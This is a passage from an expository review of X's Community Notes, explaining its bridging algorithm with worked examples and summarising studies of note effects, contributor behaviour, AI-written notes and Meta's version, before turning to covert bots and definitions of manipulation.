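Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes as Birdwatch in January 2021 (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). A contributor who thinks a post is misleading can write a short note that adds context. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and ordinary users see it only if the ratings are good enough.

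A team at Twitter developed the algorithm that evaluates the ratings and described it in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). Contributors mostly rated notes on posts they came across while using Twitter, so people who followed a post's author were more likely to rate the notes on it. Notes on a politician's post would therefore draw many ratings from the politician's supporters, and the result of a simple vote would depend partly on who happened to rate them.

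Birdwatch at first used a strict version of such a vote, in which a note needed at least five ratings, with at least 84% of them "helpful". The platform switched to the new algorithm on February 28, 2022, and told contributors in a banner that a majority would no longer decide, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). X now explains that a note appears if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful, and it publishes the code and the ratings. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, the version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads also requires agreement among people who normally disagree.

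### The model behind the score

The algorithm has no information about anyone's party. It uses only the table of who rated which note and how, counting a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

- **μ, the overall mean,** reflects how readily contributors in general rate notes as helpful.
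- **iᵤ, the rater intercept,** is higher for lenient raters and lower for harsh ones.
- **fᵤ and fₙ, the rater factor and the note factor,** are positions on a single viewpoint axis. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- **iₙ, the note intercept,** is whatever helpfulness remains after the other terms have explained what they can. It serves as the note's score.

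The computer starts with rough values for all these numbers and adjusts them step by step to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15 (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part adds up the squared prediction errors. People who rate the same notes alike end up with similar factors, because that is the easiest way to reduce the errors. The rest penalizes large parameter values, which keeps a few ratings from swaying the estimates too much. This mattered in the pilot, where half of the notes had four ratings or fewer.

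The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high intercept only if people with different factors rate it as helpful. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 gets the status "currently rated helpful", and X shows it. Notes at −0.08 or below are "currently rated not helpful", and those in between have the status "needs more ratings".

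### Two notes compared

To see how the score differs from a vote, suppose raters fall into two camps, with factors of +1 and −1, all rater intercepts are zero, the overall mean is 0.2, and there is no penalty.

All 16 raters in the +1 camp find note A helpful, and all 4 in the −1 camp find it unhelpful. The model can predict these ratings exactly if

0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

Adding the two equations gives iₙ = 0.3, and subtracting them gives fₙ = 0.5. In each camp, 7 of 10 raters find note B helpful. The model can't predict each of these ratings, so its best prediction is the average, 0.7, for both camps. That requires fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.5.

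| | Helpful in the +1 camp | Helpful in the −1 camp | Helpful overall | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Note B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

A majority vote ranks A above B, but the algorithm shows only B. Under the old 84% rule X would have shown neither. Eight more supporters from the +1 camp would have taken A to 86% and onto the site, while its intercept would have stayed at 0.3. With camps at +1 and −1 and no penalty, the intercept is simply the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the overall mean:

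iₙ = (p₊ + p₋) / 2 − μ

Each camp counts equally, however many of its members turn up.

### Why many notes wait for more ratings

The penalty adds a requirement that the example leaves out. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that in X's current system it has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that pull its intercept toward zero. A note with k ratings gets approximately

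iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 9)

where r̄ is the average part of its ratings that the other terms do not explain. For note B this is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. With 20 ratings its intercept is therefore about 0.35 instead of 0.5, and X does not show it. It would need 36 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. A note that everyone rates as helpful has an r̄ of 0.8 in this example and needs only nine.

This delay makes it harder for a note to pass by luck or through a handful of people acting together, but it also blocks notes that would probably have passed. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met all the main requirements except the intercept of 0.40. A third of them would have met that one too if further ratings had resembled the ones they already had. But among such notes that were at least 180 days old, 69% received no ratings from eligible raters after the third day.

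The strength of the penalty depends on how the code scales it. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) use the same weights, 0.15 and 0.03, but scale them so that the penalty on an intercept counts for only 0.15 of one rating, which would hardly affect a note with five ratings. Laprevotte scales the weights differently, and both papers describe their scaling as X's own. Andreou and Sirivianos also find that publication depends steeply on the number of ratings. This fits Laprevotte's version better, though notes also collect ratings because X has shown them.

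A helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a note leans toward the +1 camp, with a factor of 0.45, and has just passed the threshold of 0.40. Another member of that camp then rates it as helpful, which counts as 1. The model already expected 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 from this person based on viewpoint alone, so the rating leaves only 0.35 for the intercept to explain. Because this is below 0.40, it lowers the score, possibly to below the threshold. This makes some sense, since one more supporter from the same camp is no evidence of agreement between camps, but a contributor who rates a note as helpful to support it is unlikely to expect this effect.

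Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its support is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already published, and its opposition is no stronger. He counts support and opposition separately for each side of the axis. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule chose 75% of the notes X had published and 35,945 others. When both systems chose a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Because the rule relies on X's earlier decisions, it inherits any bias in them.

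### Whose ratings count

The algorithm described by Wojcik and colleagues fits the model twice. The first fit includes notes with at least five ratings and raters who have rated at least ten notes, and gives each note a provisional status. The algorithm then drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional status less than 66% of the time. It also drops raters who have written notes, unless their helpful notes outnumber their unhelpful ones by at least five to one. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings before the second fit.

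The algorithm checks a rater's record using only ratings made before a note had a status, so nobody can build a good record by copying the outcome. The filter keeps out careless and hostile raters, but it can also remove people who were right when most others were wrong.

X has since added other conditions. A note's factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a condition note A would also fail, and its helpful ratings must outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. X also runs separate models for particular topics and groups of users. It refits the main model every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks before it locks. X shows about one note in ten.

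Before the switch, Twitter tested whether the new algorithm chose notes that appealed to both parties. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 users, Republicans rated its notes as helpful about 10 percentage points more often than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about 3 points more often. But the team used this same survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's advantage. The April 2022 survey tested new notes but had no comparison with the old rule. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found those notes helpful. The algorithm may have narrowed the gap between the parties, but a large gap remained.

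### Quality depends on who counts as neutral

The model is meant to separate a note's quality from its viewpoint. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that ratings alone cannot do this, because someone has to decide which viewpoint counts as neutral. Their argument rests on a simple identity. Subtract any number γ from every rater's factor and add γfₙ to every note's intercept, and no predicted rating changes:

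(iₙ + γfₙ) + (fᵤ − γ)fₙ = iₙ + fᵤfₙ

If γ is 0.6 in the example of notes A and B, the +1 camp has a factor of 0.4 and the −1 camp a factor of −1.6. Note A's intercept rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while B's stays at 0.5 because its factor is zero. The predictions for A are the same as before, since 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 0. But A now ranks above B, and X would show both notes if the 0.40 threshold were the only test.

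The two sets of numbers are different explanations of the same votes. In the original, two equally partisan camps disagree about A, while in the new one, A's supporters are moderates and its opponents are extremists. It is impossible to tell from the ratings which explanation is true. Gamba and colleagues prove that the order of any two notes with different leanings can be reversed in this way, so the problem affects every method that uses only ratings.

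The algorithm still produces one answer, because the penalty favors small numbers and so picks the version that has them. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that quality and leaning are unrelated, Gamba and colleagues find that the estimated quality of a note is

estimated quality = true quality + s × (average rater's viewpoint) × (note's leaning)

where s lies between 0 and 1. If raters are neutral on average, the extra term vanishes and the notes end up in the right order. If they lean right, right-leaning notes get a bonus and left-leaning ones lose by it. In the study's example, a left-leaning note has a quality of 0.8 and a leaning of −1, a right-leaning one has a quality of 0.6 and a leaning of +1, and the average rater is at 0.5. The worse note comes out ahead if s is greater than 0.2. In the study's simulations with equal penalties, s was about 0.5 for modestly skewed groups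 of raters.

By the same formula, a heavier penalty on note intercepts reduces the bonus, so the five-to-one ratio in Community Notes should help a little. Dropping raters also changes the bonus, because it changes the average viewpoint. Gamba and colleagues used simulated ratings and did not estimate how far X's raters are from neutral, so their result does not show how many notes X has misjudged. They think a skew is likely because contributors choose to take part.

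Information from outside the ratings could settle the question. Experts could judge a sample of notes, which would set the neutral point at the experts' viewpoint, or the algorithm could give credit for signs of quality such as cited sources. The algorithm could instead require high approval from each side separately. Note A would fail that test wherever the neutral point lay, because nobody in the −1 camp approved of it.

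### Disagreements off the left–right axis

The model gives each rater and each note only one factor. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second in 2022, but it barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one factor to avoid overfitting (fitting noise in a small dataset) and expected to add more as the program grew.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million public ratings of 2.3 million notes, allowing two factors instead of one. To check that the second factor captured something real, they hid 2% of the ratings in a later, smaller release of the data and predicted them. The typical error fell from 0.377 with no factors to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, but adding a third only reduced it to 0.289.

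The first factor separates left from right. Notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on the second factor, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They did not measure trust directly, and part of the second factor may reflect region or language. But it is more than a label for certain topics, because when they learned raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of COVID-19 and Ukraine notes, the second factor reduced the error by more than the first did.

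X rarely shows notes that divide people on the trust axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right division, X published 71.5% of those nearest the neutral point on the trust axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

An example like notes A and B shows why. Suppose half the people in each political camp trust health agencies and rate a note about vaccines as helpful, and the other half do not. Approval is 50% in both camps, so the note gets a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.3, and X does not show it. A vague note that appealed to a random half of readers would get the same numbers. A model with a trust axis could tell the two notes apart, but it would still give the vaccine note an intercept of 0.3. Andreou and Sirivianos found that these notes also had low intercepts in the real data, with either one factor or two.

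Adding an axis would therefore not be enough to publish such notes, because X would also have to change the rule. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present system, while accepting agreement across either one would be looser. Under the looser rule, X could show a vaccine note that people who distrust health agencies reject, as long as both left and right supported it. Showing the note might be right if it is accurate, but ratings can't establish that it is.

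### How Polis scores the same votes

Polis sorts participants into a few opinion groups by how they have voted, then multiplies the groups' approval rates. If the two camps in the example were its groups, note A would score 1.00 × 0 = 0 and note B would score 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so Polis would also rank B higher.

Community Notes and Polis can score notes with lopsided support differently. Suppose everyone in one camp and a fifth of the other rate a note as helpful. The camps' average approval is 60%, so in the simplified model the intercept is 0.60 − 0.2 = 0.40, which just passes. The note's factor is 0.4, which is also within X's limit. A note that 60% of each camp finds helpful gets the same intercept. Polis multiplies the camps' approval rates, so it would give the lopsided note 0.20 and the even one 0.36. Multiplying lets strong support in one camp make up for weak support in the other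 much less than averaging does. X's description of its rule, which emphasizes different points of view, sounds closer to multiplying.

The product uses each group's actual approval rate, so it also does not depend on a neutral point. It does depend on how the software divides people into groups. Someone near a boundary has to be put on one side or the other, and the number of groups changes the scores. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.34 with three, so a fixed threshold like X's 0.40 would mean different things in consultations with different numbers of groups. Wojcik and colleagues prefer a continuous axis because it avoids sorting people into groups.

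## What the records of Community Notes show

X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, so outside researchers can follow what happens after a note passes or fails. In this section, bridging again means agreement. Researchers have measured how notes affect the posts they correct, whether people trust the notes and how contributors behave, but not feelings toward the other party. The results therefore cannot show whether agreeing on a correction makes opponents less hostile.

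### What a note does to a post

In a randomized test that Twitter ran, notes reduced people's likes and reposts of misleading posts by 25% to 34% (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*). Because the test measured the individual decisions of scattered users, it missed the effect on how far a post spreads. Posts travel through chains of reposts, so a modest change in each person's behavior can greatly change how many people see them.

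Slaughter and colleagues instead tracked 40,078 whole posts from March to June 2023, recording their views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes. Contributors had proposed a note on every one of these posts, but X showed a note on only 6,757. The other 33,321 supplied the comparison group. For each post with a note, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison posts that had spread at nearly the same pace before the note appeared:

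Ŷᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wⱼ Yⱼ(t)

Here Yⱼ(t) is the number of reposts (or views, likes or replies) of comparison post j at time t, wⱼ is its weight, and Ŷᵢ(t) estimates the number post i would have had without a note. Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears. Two comparison posts with 1,200 and 700 reposts, weighted 60% and 40%, also average 1,000. If that average later reaches 1,500 and the real post reaches 1,270, the note prevented an estimated 230 reposts, which is 46% of the 500 expected after the note appeared but only 15% of the 1,500 expected in total.

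| Two days after the note | Change in what came after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes appear late, when only about a quarter of the average post's reposts are still to come (11.6 ÷ 46.1 ≈ 0.25).

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024, and uses a different comparison. The researchers matched each post that had a note with a similar post that had none, based on the author's following, the topic and the tone, among other things. They treated the matched post as if it had received a note at the same age and compared how reposts changed on both. For example, if reposts fell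 from 100 an hour to 20 on posts with notes and from 100 to 50 on the matched posts, the notes would have reduced reposts by 60%, because 20 is 60% less than 50. The researchers estimated a reduction of 61.2% over the 12 hours after a note appeared, rising from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth.

The gap between 46% and 61% narrows when the two studies are compared over the same months. Slaughter and colleagues cite monthly estimates from an earlier version of Chuai and colleagues' study, and these range from 45.6% to 55.2% for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied. Chuai and colleagues also found that notes had become more effective since 2022.

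Both studies compare posts whose notes won agreement with posts whose notes did not. If the posts in the first group were more obviously false, people might have stopped sharing them anyway. Slaughter and colleagues repeated their analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and their conclusions held. They also ran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour. These checks make it unlikely that differences between the posts explain the whole effect.

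Authors also delete posts that receive notes. X's data do not record when a post disappeared, so Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with posts whose notes scored just below it. These notes are nearly alike, but X shows only those above the threshold, so the comparison is the closest thing to a randomized experiment in the public data. The odds of deletion were 94% higher just above the threshold (99% confidence interval 61% to 134%). If authors deleted 5% of posts just below it, they would delete about 9% just above it. Account suspensions did not jump at the threshold, so the deletions do not seem to come from X enforcing its rules.

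### Who stops sharing

Chuai and colleagues examined the people who reposted about 3,100 of the posts. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 62.5% among left-leaning users and 62.6% among right-leaning users. People who often saw misinformation responded as much as people who rarely did. This is good evidence that the notes displayed on X work on both sides, as a rule based on cross-group approval is supposed to ensure.

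The response depended more on people's relationship with the post's author. Reposts fell by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6% among people who had. Similarly, Slaughter and colleagues found that posts with notes traveled through shorter chains of reposts than posts without notes that grew by the same amount, so notes probably had more influence on people further from the author. They suggest that homophily may explain this, because people close to an author tend to share the author's beliefs. Notes also had less effect on posts by accounts with many followers and on posts about politics or health.

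Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell more on right-leaning posts with notes (55.1%) than on left-leaning ones (41.8%). They had expected the opposite, because Republicans had rated notes as less helpful. They caution that the finding is only an association, since the posts may have differed in other ways.

A drop in reposts does not necessarily mean that fewer people believe a post. According to Chuai and colleagues, X does not reduce the visibility of posts with notes, so the drop comes from users' choices. But some users may still agree with a post and not want to be seen sharing it. Views fell much less than reposts, so many people still saw the posts, and seeing a false claim can make people more likely to accept it later.

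### Late notes and missing notes

Bertani and colleagues report that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while a post collects half of its reposts in about 6 hours. Chuai and colleagues report a median delay of 18.1 hours and an average of 62.9 hours, which is higher because some notes take much longer than the rest. In their data, only 13.5% of notes appeared before the post had collected half of its reposts.

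| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts in the group with the slowest notes gained 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than their synthetic controls, so a late note may draw attention to a post that people had forgotten.

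Using a model, Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced a post's total reposts over its first 36 hours by an average of 14.9%. They project that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post, and not statistically significant if every note had appeared after more than 24 hours. Both studies show that speed is important.

The 14.9% applies only to posts that received a visible note. Contributors had tried to correct all 237,180 posts in this study, and X showed a note on 15% of them. Bertani and colleagues put the share of such posts that show a note at 13%, and De and colleagues put it at 9%, according to Laprevotte. None of these figures include misleading posts on which nobody proposed a note. Laprevotte also cites a study of the feature's gradual introduction that found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

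Coverage also varies by language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) classified 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025 in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*. Five languages accounted for more than 90% of the notes. X showed 7.8% of English notes, 5.8% of Polish ones and 24.3% of Serbian ones. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no visible notes. Hindi had only 391 notes, although India is among the countries that post most on X. X uses looser scoring models for smaller communities, but these cannot help where almost nobody writes or rates notes.

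Laprevotte proposes using already published notes as precedents for notes that need only more ratings. He counts 178,783 such notes. In his replay of past ratings, adding his rule to X's existing system would have increased the number of published notes by 39%.

Laprevotte judged the extra notes by ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These raters were less likely to have a stake in the post because they had not come across it in their own feeds. Counting only ratings of "helpful" or "not helpful", 85.8% were "helpful" for notes that only his rule published, 86.5% for notes that only X published, and 92.0% for notes that both published. By this measure, the extra notes are about as good as X's more marginal choices.

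The rule would do less to reduce delay, since it would publish notes a median of under an hour sooner, while the average delay is about a day. It would also be easier for groups to exploit. In Laprevotte's tests, five established accounts acting together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% under X's current system.

### Trust in notes

In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tested whether people trust notes more than simple warning labels. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. They randomly varied whether people saw the misleading posts with no fact-check, a label saying experts had found the post misleading, the same label attributed to the community, or a real note that X contributors had rated helpful.

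People rated their trust in the fact-checks on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. The expert label averaged 0.59, the community label 0.57 and the note 0.63. After adjusting for differences between people and posts, Drolsbach and colleagues estimate that people trusted notes 4.8 points out of 100 more than expert labels. Notes also helped people most in recognizing misleading posts, raising their ratings of how misleading the posts were by 9.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the expert label.

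The gain in trust was smaller among Trump supporters than among Biden supporters, especially for posts that suited the reader's own politics. On those posts, trust rose 2.3 points among Trump supporters and 6.4 points among Biden supporters. Notes therefore raised trust on both sides but slightly widened the difference between them.

Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that people trusted notes because they explain why a post is misleading, not because ordinary users wrote them. The community label's slightly lower rating supports this. But the experiment included no explanations written by experts, so it cannot show whether people would trust those as much as notes. Participants also saw a fact-check on every misleading post. On X most misleading posts have none, and people may take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate. Slaughter and colleagues could not test for this effect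 either.

### Accuracy, politics and sources

In the best-known check of accuracy, a study cited by Laprevotte, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. That is a high rate for notes written by volunteers, but the study covers only one subject, on which good sources are easy to find.

Accurate notes often fail to appear. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation did not get enough agreement. This is a predictable result of requiring agreement, since a true statement that one side rejects cannot pass.

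Contributors are more likely to challenge posts from the other political side and to rate notes by their own side as helpful, according to earlier research cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 98,685 posts in English on which at least five users had asked for a note. Contributors wrote a note on just over half of them, and were less likely to do so if the post was political. Posts by Republicans were more likely to get a note than posts by Democrats.

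The Republican posts may have contained more errors, or contributors may have been more willing to correct them. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for how misleading each post was, but it relies on estimates by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so errors in those estimates could create or hide a partisan difference. The researchers estimate that the requests led to notes on only about 12% of the posts. Those notes scored as more helpful and less polarizing than others, partly because experienced contributors chose the more misleading posts.

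Few notes cite professional fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues found that 3.2% of notes linked to organizations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. An earlier study they cite found links to professional fact-checkers in at least 5% of English notes and 7% of those that X showed. X showed 12.7% of the notes with certified sources and 8.1% of the rest, and contributors rejected notes with certified sources less often. The gap was much wider in Japanese, where X showed 25.2% of notes with certified sources and 11.6% of notes overall. In Italian, where contributors cited fact-checkers most, such notes did slightly worse than average.

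These comparisons do not show that citing a fact-checker makes a note succeed, because professional fact-checkers tend to cover claims that are clearly disprovable. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) similarly reports that, for sources in general, notes citing politically unbiased ones do better. That fits the scoring rule, since a note that cites a source one side distrusts will get fewer helpful ratings from that side.

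### What changed among contributors

A rule that rewards cross-group agreement might also change how people rate notes. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before Twitter replaced its majority rule on February 28, 2022, with the seven months after. Before the change, contributors' estimated viewpoints formed two separate clusters, which became less distinct over the following months. The same happened among people who rated notes in both periods, so newcomers do not account for all of the shift.

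The researchers then built a network for each period. They drew a positive link from one contributor to another if the first had mostly rated the second's notes as helpful, and a negative link if the first had mostly rated them as unhelpful. They left out pairs with mixed ratings or too few ratings.

| Measure | Majority rule | Bridging algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (how sharply the network divides into clusters) | 0.85 | 0.56 |
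| Alignment (how closely the links fit two opposing camps) | 0.740 | 0.649 |
| Share of links that are negative | 32% | 39% |

Alignment depends on counting links that do not fit. If contributors formed two perfect camps, every link within a camp would be positive and every link between camps negative. The researchers searched for the division into two camps that left the fewest misfits, and compared it with the same network after shuffling the positive and negative signs at random:

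alignment = 1 − (misfits in the real network / misfits after shuffling)

A score of 0.740 means that the real network had 26% as many misfits as chance would produce, and 0.649 means 35%. Contributors therefore became somewhat less divided into two camps, but they also rated one another more negatively.

The algorithm may have caused this, since Twitter told contributors about the new rule in a banner. But everyone switched at the same time, so no group remained under the old rule for comparison. The number of people rating notes also roughly doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813. Twitter's announcement of the algorithm described an expansion of the program as well, and contributors may have responded to that. Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the switch. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes about Ukraine divide raters more by what seems to be trust in institutions than by left and right.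 An increase in such notes could have made the left-right divide look weaker without anyone becoming less partisan.

New contributors earn the right to write notes by rating other notes in line with their eventual outcome. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this rule caused the rise in negative ratings, because finding a flaw in a note is easier than checking its source. However, Alimohammadi and colleagues date the rule to September 2022, the last month of the period in question, so it can explain little of the rise.

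The evidence on quality is even weaker. Bertani and colleagues asked 10 people to judge each of 160 notes, half from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). They drew the notes at random, whether or not the algorithm had approved them, so the comparison is of the notes people wrote and cannot show whether the new algorithm picks better ones.

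Alimohammadi and colleagues studied the September 2022 rule, which ties contributors' standing to whether their ratings match a note's final status. Over the following months, the share of raters in the smaller political camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the center. The researchers interpret this as conformity, in which people in the minority learn to predict a note's final status instead of giving their own opinion.

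They also found that visible notes became more common on all topics, but the increase was smaller on controversial ones. The share of posts with a successful first note rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on others. Both increases may be partly due to looser standards for a helpful note, which X introduced at about the same time. X also made notes visible to everyone in the United States that October, so this study has the same weakness as the earlier one.

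The two studies interpret a narrower gap between raters differently. Bertani and colleagues treat movement toward the center as a sign of less polarization, while Alimohammadi and colleagues treat it as a sign that people are hiding their disagreement. Ratings alone cannot distinguish the two, but a survey that asked contributors for their private opinion of a note, with no effect on their standing, might.

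### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect software that writes notes. X labels these notes as AI-written for raters. People still rate them, and the same algorithm decides which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), written partly by members of X's team, had discussed having language models help produce notes while people judge them.

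The largest such program is X's own Community Writer, which uses versions of the language model Grok. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the Community Notes team, measured its work over four weeks in June 2026. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. The number of notes X shows each day has risen by 86% since X began letting outside software take part.

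The program uses one model to predict which posts are likely to end up with a visible note, and in the largest feed of candidates this model discards 83% of the posts. Grok then researches the remaining posts and drafts notes, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After publication, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

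X also limits how many notes each program can submit, according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rejected) / all notes with enough ratings

A program with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Ovadya argued that writers would adapt if platforms rewarded cross-group approval, and software under this rule has clearly adapted. But it adapts to what raters approve, which is not quite the same as what is true or important. A program that avoids posts where agreement is unlikely will tend to avoid the most divisive ones. Miller and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the program's notes.

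The researchers describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, because 42% of posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a person. They infer that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. But contributors may also have given up on posts that the software reached first. Among posts where both a person and the Community Writer had proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. The growth in visible notes suggests that the software has added more notes than it has displaced, though some of that growth might have happened without it.

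Li and Bakker (2026) compared AI and human notes more directly in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran a program that wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but raters rejected a smaller share of the AI notes (1.1%, against 4.1% of the human ones).

The AI notes started late because X gave the program a post only after enough users had flagged it. They received a median of 22 ratings, versus 51 for human notes, and X's algorithm holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes, 0.21 versus 0.18. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the two tied in 71% of comparisons, the AI note won in 15.8%,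 and the human note won in 13.2%.

The average hides a political difference. On a scale where "not helpful" is 0 and "helpful" is 1, Li and Bakker estimate the advantage of an AI note as

advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

Here f is the rater's position, negative for the left and positive for the right. A neutral rater rates an AI note 0.104 higher than a human one, and a rater at −0.5 rates it 0.100 higher. At +0.5 the difference is only 0.013, and raters beyond about +0.55 rate human notes higher. The average ratings support Li and Bakker's description of AI notes as acceptable across the political spectrum, but by this estimate AI notes have very little advantage over human ones among right-leaning raters, whose approval a note also needs.

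The choice of sources may be one reason. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, and cited posts on X much less often. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and less often called them argumentative. But they called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as though they were factual claims.

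Other systems combine human and AI writing. Supernotes merges several proposed notes into one that should appeal to more raters, but its developers tested it on recruited participants, not on X. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it using contributors' ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). The Habermas Machine uses a similar procedure, and its participants preferred statements revised in response to their critiques.

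All these systems depend on volunteers to rate the notes. Even with AI writers, 54% of the notes that have neither passed nor failed have fewer than the ten ratings they effectively need to be published. Writing notes faster will not clear this backlog by itself, and more notes could make it worse. The Community Writer's early deletions help by saving ratings for notes more likely to pass.

### Meta's version and other platforms

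Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop working with professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopt community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has so far published a smaller share of its notes than X has. Laprevotte puts Meta's share at 6%, citing a March 2026 assessment by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. He also reports the Board's conclusion that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to other countries. YouTube and TikTok have tested similar features.

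It is harder to say whether Meta's notes reduce sharing. Meta's earlier fact-checking program labeled posts that fact-checkers judged false and showed them to fewer people, and Meta claimed that the two measures together cut later sharing by about 80%. Chuai and colleagues compare this with the 61.2% reduction they found for notes on X, where a note does not limit a post's distribution. Outsiders cannot check Meta's figure, and Meta, unlike X, does not publish its scoring code.

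The change could also affect the notes. According to Stewart and colleagues, Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organizations in 2024. After its announcement, 30% of these organizations expected to publish less and 8% thought they might close. Contributors cite them in only a small share of notes, but many languages have just one certified organization.

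## Covert agents and the line between mediation and manipulation

Community Notes works largely in the open, but other go-betweens have worked in secret. The bots that Yang and colleagues ran on Twitter posed as white men in London, and many aNobii users mistook a data-collecting script for a person. Here "bridging" can mean contact, exposure or agreement, because an agent that provides any of them can mediate between people or manipulate them.

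### Two accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately steers people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, in a way they do not notice and could not easily discover. Persuaders, who offer reasons the other person can weigh, and coercers, who leave only one reasonable option, usually act in the open.

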